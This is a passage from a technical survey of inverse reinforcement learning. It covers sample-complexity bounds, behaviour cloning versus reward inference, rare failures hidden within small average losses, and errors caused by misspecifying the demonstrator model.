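| hall, push | h − 0.9k | 0.19h′ − 0.09k′ |
| study, push | k − 0.9h | k′ − 0.9h′ |

The top two rows give h′ = h and k′ = k. The third row then gives 0.81h = 0.81k, so h = k and the two rewards differ by the constant 0.1h, which doesn't affect the best policy here. Watching the demonstrator at the working door with a discount factor of 0.8 would also force h = k.

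An optimal demonstrator reveals much less about c at the sticking door. If they push, c is at most 0.9, and if they stay, c is between 0.9 and 9.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose environments for demonstrations from a fixed list. The learner first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. The method assumes known transition functions, a reward that is linear in known features and an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known β. It estimates the demonstrator's policy from the data.

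Their guarantee is that, after the warm-up, the largest policy loss in any listed environment shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. For an environment outside the list, the guarantee includes an extra error term for the parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this term.

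In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator moves aimlessly, which shows that all the ordinary squares have the same reward, and this information is useful in other mazes.

Villin and colleagues also tested rewards on 1,000 unseen random environments. After 100 demonstrations from a varied list of ten environments, the largest loss was 0.13 when the learner chose the environments and 0.20 when it took them in turn. The largest loss was 0.24 for IRL from a single environment and 0.20 for a cloned policy. In this experiment, a reward learned from one environment transferred no better than the cloned behaviour, although people often recommend IRL over cloning because rewards transfer.

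### Estimating the set from data

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and the transition function exactly. Since 2021, several groups have studied how much data the learner needs to estimate the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations when it doesn't know them exactly.

Metelli and colleagues gave the learner a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a next state. Each query also returns the demonstrator's action in that state. They showed that the error in the estimated rewards has two parts, one from estimating the demonstrator's policy and one from estimating the transition function. If the demonstrator is deterministic, observing one action per state removes the policy error. Nearly all the remaining data are used to learn the transition function, so a learner that already has an exact model of the transitions needs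 very little other data.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) does without a generative model. Its algorithm, AceIRL, has to reach a state before it can try an action there or see what the demonstrator recommends. It plans its exploration to visit the states where its reward estimate is least certain. AceIRL needs to learn about the environment as well as the recommendations, because a person who prefers treasure to a carrot may still recommend the path to the carrot if the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that knew only the recommendation would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the carrot.

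Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data any algorithm must use to estimate the set of feasible rewards. They measured error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a reward in either the true or the estimated set and the closest reward in the other. A small distance means that every feasible reward is close to an estimated one, and vice versa. The earlier papers had a weaker accuracy requirement, since they compared the sets only through selected rewards or the values that the rewards produce.

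*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), by Zhao, Wang and Bai, addresses learning from recorded data. Its bound includes a concentrability coefficient C\*, which measures how poorly the recordings cover the important states and actions. C\* is infinite if any of these never appears.

In the table, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the number of steps in a run. The orders omit logarithmic factors, except for the dependence on δ in the third row.

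| Work | What the bound counts | Demonstrator's policy | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Generative-model queries | Unknown, deterministic | SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| Lindner and colleagues | Environment transitions | Unknown | H⁵SA / ε² |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Generative-model queries | Known in the main theorem | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε² |
| *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* | Recorded episodes | Unknown | H⁴S²C\* / ε² |

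The first row assumes equal discount factors in the old and new environments. The ε in each row refers to a different error, so the rows cannot be ranked by their orders.

The 2023 bound is the most informative because it is both an upper and a lower bound. Its dependence on H falls to H² if the transition function is the same at every step. Its extra factor of S comes from the Hausdorff distance, which covers every possible reward, including the one most affected by the learner's errors. The learner therefore needs an accurate estimate of the whole distribution over next states, which takes more samples as the number of states grows. Estimating the average of one fixed quantity over the next state would take about the same number of samples however many states there are.

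The two bounds have the same order but differ greatly in practice. For a 10×10 grid with five actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound implies that some problems need about 870,000 queries, while the upper bound for uniform sampling is around 190 billion.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a generative model needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) queries. The 2021 bound for IRL is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, and Metelli and colleagues left open whether that factor is necessary. The S² dependence in the 2023 bound also appears in reward-free exploration, where a learner must prepare for any reward it might later be given. A learner recovering every feasible reward likewise has to know the environment well enough for all of them.

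All these results let the reward depend on both the state and the action. Restricting the rewards can make the problem unstable, as Metelli and colleagues show for rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose one action leads to state X with probability 0.501 and otherwise to state Y, while another leads to each with probability 0.5. If the demonstrator chooses the first action, they must like X at least as much as Y. But if the learner estimates the 0.501 as 0.499, it concludes that they like Y at least as much as X. However small such an error in the transition function is, the true and estimated feasible sets stay far apart. Many methods use state-only rewards, so a designer can't assume that a small error in the simulator will have a small effect on the feasible set.

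### What recordings cannot settle

A learner working from recorded data may never see what some actions do. If so, it can't determine the feasible set, even from infinitely many recordings. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli's *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) replaces the set with two others. The smaller contains the rewards that fit the demonstrations no matter what the unseen actions do, and the larger contains those that fit for at least one way those actions could work. *Reward Compatibility* describes them as the tightest subset and superset of the feasible set that are learnable from such data.

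For example, suppose nobody has pushed the door from inside the study, and pushing it from the hall is harmless. If a push from the study does nothing, r(study, push) can be at most 1. If it leads back to the hall, r(study, push) can be up to 1.9. The smaller set therefore includes values only up to 1, while the larger set includes values up to 1.9. A cautious learner should plan with the larger set, because the smaller one may leave out the true reward.

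Earlier algorithms for estimating the feasible set don't scale to large state spaces, so *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), by the same three researchers, evaluates individual rewards instead. Its learner explores the environment and uses recorded demonstrations to estimate how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of optimal under any reward that a user proposes. A gap of zero means that the reward is feasible, and a small gap means that it nearly is. The method doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's policy in advance.

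### When no demonstrator is optimal

One way to relax the demanding assumption of exact optimality is to add imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one. Each imperfect demonstrator rules out rewards under which they would have done worse than expected, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that estimating the remaining set of rewards takes more generative-model queries than with one optimal demonstrator alone.

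In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, the user specifies an upper limit on each demonstrator's policy loss. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's loss under that reward is within their limit.

At the robot's fork, the short route has a total penalty of 2 + c and the long route has a total penalty of 6, where c is the penalty for the red tile. Suppose one demonstrator takes the short route, and the user declares that its total penalty is at most 2 above that of the better route. Then c is at most 6. If another demonstrator takes the long route, and the user declares that its total penalty is at most 1 above that of the better route, then c is at least 3. Together, the two demonstrations place c between 3 and 6, although neither demonstrator is known to be optimal.

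Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations but never enlarge it. The paper proves that in two situations this set comes close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small. In the second, no demonstrator is close to optimal, but for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out. The paper also constructs data on which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error while this method's error bound becomes as small as desired.

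These theorems assume that the learner knows exactly how often each demonstrator takes each action in each state, so they don't establish how many demonstrations it needs. They also depend on the declared limits being high enough. If the red tile's true penalty is 8, the demonstrator on the short route loses 4, so a declared limit of 2 excludes the true reward. A higher limit is safer for a user who is unsure, though it gives a larger set of rewards.

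### From a set to a policy

Even a perfect estimate of the feasible set doesn't guarantee a safe policy. The set always includes the all-zero reward, and a learner that picked it could do anything, even in the environment where it watched the demonstrator.

The PAC guarantees don't prevent this, because they only require each estimated reward to be close to some feasible reward, which may not be the demonstrator's. In the two rooms, a learner that returns the harmless-push reward has zero error even if each push really costs 5. In Metelli and colleagues' experiments on 200 random environments, a learner that picked a random reward from the estimated set improved with more data but did worse than learners that used the margin or maximum entropy to pick one.

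Planning for the worst reward in the set limits how much the robot can lose. Suppose the penalty for a push is between 0 and 9 and the other rewards are fixed. A robot that keeps pushing the sticking door could lose about 42.6, while one that stays in the hall could lose at most 4.7. Of these two policies, a cautious robot chooses to stay and never reaches the study, which is a waste if pushing is harmless. The choice again depends on how the user limits the size of the rewards. The exact worst-case policy is generally hard to compute.

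Averaging over the rewards that fit the demonstrations is a less cautious alternative. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that a uniform prior over rewards makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They instead use a uniform prior over V and ζ, within limits that make every deterministic policy equally likely. As in Bayesian IRL, the learner then only has to plan for the mean reward, which they call the centroid.

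For an optimal demonstrator, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In an unvisited state, it is one divided by the number of actions. V is as likely to be positive as negative, so it cancels out, leaving only the average penalty for departing from the demonstration. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, the centroid is the log probability of each action.

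A learner can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone, without knowing the demonstrator's policy or the transition function. For a deterministic demonstrator who visits n states, it recovers the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ over the demonstrations if their number is at least

ln(n/δ) / p

where p is the chance that a demonstration includes the state it is least likely to reach. With 20 states, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 60 demonstrations. An entropy-regularised demonstrator is far more expensive, because the learner has to estimate the probabilities of rare actions. With five actions, each with a probability of at least 0.05, and an allowed error of 0.1 in the centroid, the corresponding formula requires about 26 million.

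Sixty demonstrations is few, but the centroid contains little beyond what the demonstrator did. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10×10 grid with the directions of the arrow actions reversed. The resulting policies mostly repeated the demonstrator's actions in the states where the demonstrator had taken them. At the sticking door, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for every push from the hall, so the robot would keep pushing even if the door were locked. If each push carries a penalty of 5, the robot loses 21.6, the same as a robot that treats pushing as harmless.

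## Whether inferring a reward takes fewer demonstrations than copying

A robot that stays in the building where its demonstrator worked doesn't need a reward that transfers to other environments. It could copy the demonstrator through behavioural cloning, which needs neither a simulator nor a planner. Defenders of reward inference argue that it needs fewer demonstrations, because a learner that knows how the environment works can plan its way back after a mistake, and because ten reward weights should take less data to estimate than an action for every state. Defenders of cloning reply that it seemed to need more demonstrations mostly because the analysis was loose.

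Most of this work measures the shortfall, the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's, which equals the policy loss if the demonstrator is optimal.

### How copying errors add up

The old case against cloning goes back to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Suppose a cloned policy takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step of an H-step run, and each step is worth up to 1. A wrong action can lead to a state that nobody demonstrated, where the policy has nothing to copy. In the worst case it earns nothing for the rest of the run. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the sum. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs H − t + 1, so the shortfall is

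Σ_t ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H − t + 1) ≤ εH²

With ε = 0.001, the loss is 0.055 over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100 steps, so a run ten times as long loses about ninety times as much. If the robot could get back on track after losing only 1 per mistake, the 100-step run would lose only about 0.1. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, tries to teach this kind of recovery. The learner runs its own policy, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on those actions.

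The argument shows how much a policy with error rate ε can lose, but not how large ε will be. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, cloning has a shortfall of exactly zero after one demonstration.

They therefore asked how well any learner can do with n demonstrations in an environment with S states, if the demonstrator may act differently at each step. At a given step, a state that the demonstrator reaches with probability p is missing from all n demonstrations with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The state therefore adds p(1−p)ⁿ to the chance of a mistake, and this amount is always less than 1/(2.7n). Adding up the states gives an ε of order S/n and a shortfall of order SH²/n. In the worst case, no learner can improve on that order, even one that questions the demonstrator during n runs of its own, because in a state that neither has visited, the learner doesn't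 know what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads.

### What a simulator buys

A learner that knows the transition function can do better than cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, Mimic-MD, copies a deterministic demonstrator wherever the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere, it picks actions that bring its own state frequencies close to the demonstrator's. Its shortfall is of order SH^1.5/n, so for runs of 100 steps it needs about a tenth as many demonstrations as cloning, ignoring constants. Their lower bound of SH/n rules out more than a hundredfold reduction for runs of that length. They do not prove any reduction for a demonstrator who randomises.

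This result only partly supports the case for reward inference, because Mimic-MD never infers a reward and needs fewer demonstrations because it uses the transition function. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), a learner without the transition function gains nothing in the worst case from knowing that the demonstrator pursues its reward optimally.

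### The case for cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the extra factor of H without using a simulator. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy that maximises

Σ log π(a | s)

over all the demonstrated state–action pairs. Many people already train cloned policies this way. A trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy. Maximising this sum is therefore maximum likelihood estimation for whole trajectories, even though the learner never models the environment.

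Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance D² between the demonstrator's and the learner's distributions over trajectories. D² is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are a trajectory's probabilities under the demonstrator and the learner. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never overlap. If the demonstrator's policy is one of |Π| candidates, D² is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ over the n sampled demonstrations.

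For a deterministic demonstrator, the rest of the proof takes three steps, where B is the largest possible total reward and the smallest is 0:

1. The learner can lose reward only on runs where it would disagree with the demonstrator at least once, and it loses at most B on each. The shortfall is therefore at most B times the probability of such a run.
2. Until their first disagreement, the two take the same actions and reach the same states. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control.
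3. That probability is at most 4D².

The second step is where the old argument lost a factor of H, because it counted mistakes one step at a time in the demonstrator's states and then allowed for the learner drifting away from those states. Combining the bounds, with a small adjustment to the logarithm, gives a shortfall of at most

8B ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

For a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a task with a reward of 1 for success, the bound on the shortfall is 140/n. About 14,000 demonstrations therefore guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, regardless of how many steps a run has.

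The bound can still depend on the horizon H through B or |Π|. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, B equals H. If the policy can also use an unrelated rule at each step, ln|Π| grows with H too, and the bound again scales as H², in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. Most practical systems use one network for all steps, which avoids this second factor of H.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on the order H/n for every such problem when each step can earn a reward of up to 1. Their counterexample has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The limit holds even for learners that can question the demonstrator, recover from mistakes with little loss of reward, and use the true transition function. This rules out a general advantage for reward inference, though it may still have one on particular kinds of problem.

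Copying a demonstrator who randomises takes more demonstrations. The shortfall then shrinks as √(σ² ln|Π| / n), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the return. This rate is also the best possible in general.

After Foster and colleagues rescaled the rewards in their experiments, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complicated policy. In all these tests, the demonstrator was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture, so the learner could always represent the demonstrator's policy, which no one can guarantee when the demonstrator is human.

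### Where copying is still expensive

Continuous actions are a problem for the new analysis. Two deterministic policies that steer at 10.0 and 10.1 degrees never take the same action, so the Hellinger distance between them is at its maximum even though they drive almost identically. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls the theory ill-suited to continuous control for this reason.

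*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of a simple cloned policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the dynamics are smooth and stable and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. If the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this. The walking robot had continuous actions and showed no such growth, so the worst case doesn't always occur. It can help to predict several actions at once and carry them out without new observations, or to use demonstrations in which the demonstrator deliberately explores.

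Noise in the demonstrations can increase the number needed just as much. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a demonstrator who slips with probability η at each step, and a learner meant to perform as well as the demonstrator would without slips. For demonstrations of H steps, the number that cloning needs then grows as (1−η)^−(H+2), and no other method that uses only recordings improves on this in the worst case. At η = 0.05, the factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200, and only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no slip. If the learner can instead ask what the demonstrator would do in the states the learner reaches, the number of rounds grows no faster than H².

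### The same likelihood, a different set of policies

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare cloning and reward inference directly. They model the demonstrator as entropy-regularised, with a bonus for unpredictability added to the reward. Their min–max method looks for the reward weights w under which the demonstrator seems least suboptimal, by minimising

J\*(w) − w·μ̂

Here J\*(w) is the best achievable return under w, including the bonus, and μ̂ is the average feature total in the demonstrations.

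If the environment is deterministic, this is maximum likelihood estimation again. At the robot's fork with a red-tile penalty of 1 and β = 1, J\* is about −2.95. A demonstrated short route returns −3, which is 0.05 below J\*. Its probability is 0.953, and the negative log of that is also 0.05. A long route returns −6, which is 3.05 below J\*, and the negative log of its probability, 0.047, is also 3.05. Adding up these gaps over the demonstrations gives the total logarithmic loss.

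In a random environment, a run's return also depends on luck. The effect of luck averages to zero over infinitely many runs, so the two methods still agree in the limit, but they can differ on any finite set of demonstrations. The min–max problem remains convex, whereas the maximum-likelihood problem generally does not, so the min–max problem is easier to solve.

Conversely, cloning with any set of policies is equivalent to min–max inference in which the reward for an action is proportional to the log of its probability. The choice between cloning and reward inference therefore depends on which policies the learner considers and whether it needs a simulator to compute them.

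### Why curvature gives a faster rate

Sampling error enters the min–max loss only through the average μ̂, which is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The learner therefore minimises the true loss plus a small linear term. Earlier analyses in effect bounded the learner's error by the full size of this term, which gave a bound of order 1/√n.

But the true loss curves upwards around its minimum. If the loss is x²/2 and the tilt has slope s, the lowest point moves from 0 to s. The learner's true loss is then only s²/2 above the minimum, which is of order 1/n when s = 1/√n.

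Ignoring constants, an error that falls as 1/√n is 0.1 after 100 demonstrations and 0.01 after 10,000. An error that falls as 1/n is 0.01 after 100 and 0.0001 after 10,000.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the 1/n rate for the squared error in the weights, weighted by the curvature. They also prove it for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's, which is the average log ratio of their probabilities. If no reward in the class fits the demonstrator, the rate applies to the error beyond that of the best reward in the class. The error of any estimator of d weights has a lower bound of order d/n, even if the estimator is given their approximate values. The upper and lower bounds match, apart from logarithmic factors, when the environment is deterministic and the class contains the true reward.

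The theorem covers only rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features. The learner must include the unpredictability bonus in its model of the demonstrator, though the real demonstrator doesn't have to fit that model. The theorem also requires enough demonstrations to put the estimate in the part of the bowl where the curvature is nearly constant. This minimum can be very large if the demonstrator is very consistent. If the red tile's penalty is the only unknown at the fork, the curvature is β times the product of the two routes' probabilities. The curvature is 0.045 at β = 1 but less than a trillionth at β = 10, where the theorem's minimum is in the trillions. A demonstrator who nearly always takes the short route reveals almost nothing about the exact penalty but would be easy to copy. A second version of the theorem drops the minimum but has larger constants.

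The fast rate also doesn't apply to the shortfall. For a demonstrator who randomises, the general bound on the shortfall contains the square root of the divergence. A divergence of 0.0001 after 10,000 demonstrations therefore bounds the shortfall only at order 0.01, which is no better than the old rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's direct bound on the shortfall is also of order 1/√n, but it requires only that the true reward be in the class. The exponential growth seen in cloning with continuous actions doesn't apply, because the learner plans with the real dynamics.

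They conclude that, computation aside, inferring a reward is preferable when a few reward weights can explain the demonstrator but the policy is hard to write down directly. A courier who minimises time and tolls is probably like this, since two weights determine a different turn at every junction. Cloning is preferable when the policy is simple but no reward in the class produces it, as with a guard who always turns right at a blue wall out of habit. When the reward and the policy each have d parameters, both methods achieve a rate of d/n. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real tasks resemble the courier's.

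### Trading demonstrations for time in the environment

A learner without a simulator has to collect transitions itself. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show how far collecting transitions can replace demonstrations. In each round, their algorithm runs its current policy and picks a reward that separates the demonstrator from the policies tried so far. It then fits a set of plausible transition models to all its data so far and plans with the model that gives the highest predicted return.

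To bring the shortfall below ε when total reward lies between 0 and 1, the leading terms are

demonstrations: σ_D² ln|𝓡| / ε²

runs in the environment: σ² (d ln|𝓟| + ln|𝓡|) / ε²

Here |𝓡| and |𝓟| are the numbers of candidate rewards and transition models, and d measures how hard the transitions are to explore. σ_D² is the largest variance of the demonstrator's return under any candidate reward, and σ² is the largest such variance for any policy. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the complexity of the reward but not of the environment. If there is only one candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

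The bound for cloning has ln|Π| in place of ln|𝓡|, and ln|Π| may be much larger. But if the demonstrator is deterministic and the environment is random, cloning needs only about ln|Π|/ε demonstrations, because it has to match only the actions and can ignore the environment's randomness. At ε = 0.01 and the largest possible variance of 0.25, reward inference needs about 2,500 ln|𝓡| demonstrations and cloning needs about 100 ln|Π|. Cloning then needs fewer demonstrations unless ln|Π| is more than 25 times ln|𝓡|. These are upper bounds without their constants, so the factor of 25 is only a rough guide.

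Li and colleagues compared their method with cloning on three simulated robots, using 64 demonstrations each.

| Robot | Demonstrator's return | Cloning | Li and colleagues' method | Environment steps it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,451 | about 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,170 | about 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 5,816 | about 90,000 |

Cloning used no environment steps, so the gain shown in the table came with the added requirement of interacting with the environment. Two earlier methods that also infer a reward and interact with the environment reached only 1,614 and 2,014 on the humanoid, so reward inference alone can't explain the score of 5,816. The learned transition model probably accounts for much of it.

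The researchers also varied the sizes of the networks on Walker2d. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the return, while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width reduced the return from 4,170 to 705. This fits the claim that rewards are simpler than policies, at least for rewards that engineers wrote in a few lines of code.

However, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner may fail to imitate even when the reward is simple enough for it to represent and it can question the demonstrator in the states it reaches. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner's list of transition models includes the true one. Viano and colleagues show that a learner that can ask questions only needs to be able to represent the demonstrator's value function, meaning the return the demonstrator would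 get after each action. In general, this isn't enough for a learner that has only recordings.

### A catastrophe inside a small average

All these rates control an expected shortfall or an average divergence. A policy can satisfy either while doing something terrible on rare runs.

In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the probability that the learner causes some event is at most twice the demonstrator's probability of causing it, plus D². Suppose a deterministic demonstrator never falls down the stairs, and the learner clones one of a million candidate policies from 10,000 demonstrations. With δ = 0.05, D² is at most 2 ln(20,000,000)/10,000, or about 0.0034. The guarantee therefore allows about one fall in 300 trips, or one every two weeks or so for a robot that makes 20 trips a day.

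If a fall counts as 100 extra steps, a 0.34% chance of falling adds only 0.34 steps to the average trip, which is easy to overlook. To guarantee at most one fall in a million trips, the learner would need about 34 million demonstrations.

The faster rate helps more here than it did for the shortfall. The inequality contains D² without a square root, and D² is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so if the divergence shrinks as 1/n, the D² term in the bound on the probability of a fall shrinks at least that fast. But a demonstrator who fits Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's model takes every action with some positive probability and so has some chance of falling, and twice that chance stays in the bound however large n becomes.

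*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a robot with a low imitation error can still fail when it acts, and recommends trials of the full task. But these trials can miss rare failures. A robot that falls on average once in 300 trips has a 37% chance of completing 300 trials without a fall. If the designer already knows that the stairs are dangerous, adding a constraint protects the robot with much less effort than collecting more demonstrations.

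### An experiment to settle it

The existing experiments leave the practical question open. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon but tested only cloning, while Li and colleagues compared methods but at a single number of demonstrations. A better experiment would give the same human demonstrations to three learners:

- one that clones with the logarithmic loss and predicts several actions at a time;
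- one that infers a reward and plans in a learned or given simulator;
- one that uses the same simulator to match the demonstrator's state frequencies, as Mimic-MD does, without inferring a reward.

The experimenters would vary the number of demonstrations from a handful to several thousand, and would separately vary the horizon, the reward's complexity and the policy's complexity. They would report the number of environment steps as well as demonstrations. They would also include a hazard that the demonstrators always avoid, and run each final policy about 10,000 times. A policy that falls once in 300 runs would be expected to fall about 33 times.

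The third learner is the most important comparison. If it needs as few demonstrations as the learner that infers a reward, the reduction comes from the simulator, and an engineer who wants to save the demonstrator's time should improve the simulator. If reward inference still needs fewer demonstrations, and the gap grows as the policy becomes more complicated while the reward stays simple, its defenders are right about such tasks.

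## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every method that infers a reward from demonstrations assumes some model of how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on reward, such as optimality or Boltzmann-rationality. If that model is wrong, more demonstrations still reduce sampling error, but they also make the learner more confident in the wrong reward. Researchers disagree more deeply about which model to assume than about sample complexity, because two different models can fit the same demonstrations equally well, however many there are.

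### Assuming twice the true rationality

At the robot's fork, the short route saves four ordinary steps but crosses a red tile with penalty c. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the short route with log-odds β(4 − c). Suppose c is 10 and the demonstrator's β is 0.5, but the learner assumes β is 1. The true log-odds are 0.5 × (4 − 10) = −3, so the demonstrator takes the short route on 4.7% of trips. The learner solves 1 × (4 − c) = −3 and infers that c is 7.

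More trips only strengthen this conclusion. If the learner initially gives penalties of 7 and 10 equal probability, then after 20 trips, one of them short, it considers 7 about eight times as likely as 10. After 100 trips, five of them short, the ratio is about 32,000. A VaR bound based on this posterior would tighten around the wrong penalty, much as Brown and Niekum's did in the noisy grid test at β = 50.

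The mistake is harmless at the original fork, because the long route is better under either penalty. In a building where avoiding the tile takes eight extra steps, the robot crosses it and loses 2 on every trip.

The learner gets the penalty wrong because it already knows the reward for each step. If it had to infer both values from choices at several forks, it would halve both and still choose the right route in every building. But it would also halve its estimates of policy loss, so a user who accepts losses of up to 4 would approve a policy with an estimated loss of 3 and a true loss of 6.

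### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the demonstrator model matter when the learner has unlimited data. The learner assumes a model f that turns a reward function into a policy, but the demonstrator follows a model g. If the true reward is R\*, the learner infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate ask whether R_h and R\* have the same best policies in the demonstrator's environment and, more strictly, whether they rank all policies in the same order.

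| Learner's assumption | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Entropy-regularised demonstrator | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality treats the most frequent action as the best one, so it finds the best policies even if the action frequencies follow some other formula. The result for optimal demonstrators is partly due to a strict definition of error. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always picks the same one, the learner may infer that the other is worse. This counts as an error, even though a robot that acts on it performs just as well in that environment.

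Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised demonstrators are easy to confuse, but a learner that mistakes one for the other can misjudge which option is better. Suppose one door leads to a prize worth 1, and another leads to a room where the demonstrator can take one of ten prizes worth 0.5 each. An entropy-regularised demonstrator with β = 1 gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, which is ln 10 when it chooses evenly among the ten prizes. It therefore values the room at 0.5 + ln 10 ≈ 2.8 and enters it 86% of the time. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the room is worth 1.8 more than the prize behind the first door, when the best prize in the room is worth 0.5 less.

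### How a small error becomes a large one

The later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error. It uses a distance between two reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, no bound on the error below 0.5 holds for every reward function, however small the mistake. This applies to all three standard models of the demonstrator, in any environment where actions make a difference.

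In the three-state example, a demonstrator can borrow 9,000 now and repay 10,000 at the next step, or do nothing. If their discount factor is 0.89, the loan is worth 9,000 − 8,900 = 100, and with β = 0.01 they take it 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 values the loan at zero and expects them to take it half the time. It can explain the higher rate by adding a reward of 100 for the act of borrowing. With that reward, it would also recommend borrowing 10 and repaying 20 at the next step.

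The error equals the mistake in the discount factor times the repayment, so its size is limited only by the size of the rewards. It arises only if large gains and losses nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that a designer might exclude such rewards, but the remaining rewards must still include the true one. A designer can't realistically get the discount factor exactly right instead, because estimates for people vary widely, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which no single γ can reproduce.

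A wrong transition function can even make the learner infer that a bad move is good. Suppose that on an icy floor, steering right moves the robot straight right or along either right-hand diagonal, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving along either diagonal. Both average 1 for steering right on ice, so a demonstrator steers the same way under either. If the learner believes the floor was dry, it concludes that moving straight right is good. If the second reward is the true one, a robot that then steers right on a dry floor loses 1 at every step.

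Another of their theorems sounds just as bad but matters less in practice. It shows that in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, if one route at a fork is better by 0.01, a demonstrator with β = 1 takes it 50.25% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The distance is then 1, because it ignores the scale of the rewards, but the robot loses only 0.01 per trip.

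### A more favourable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but also start with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose reward is far from the one the learner infers.

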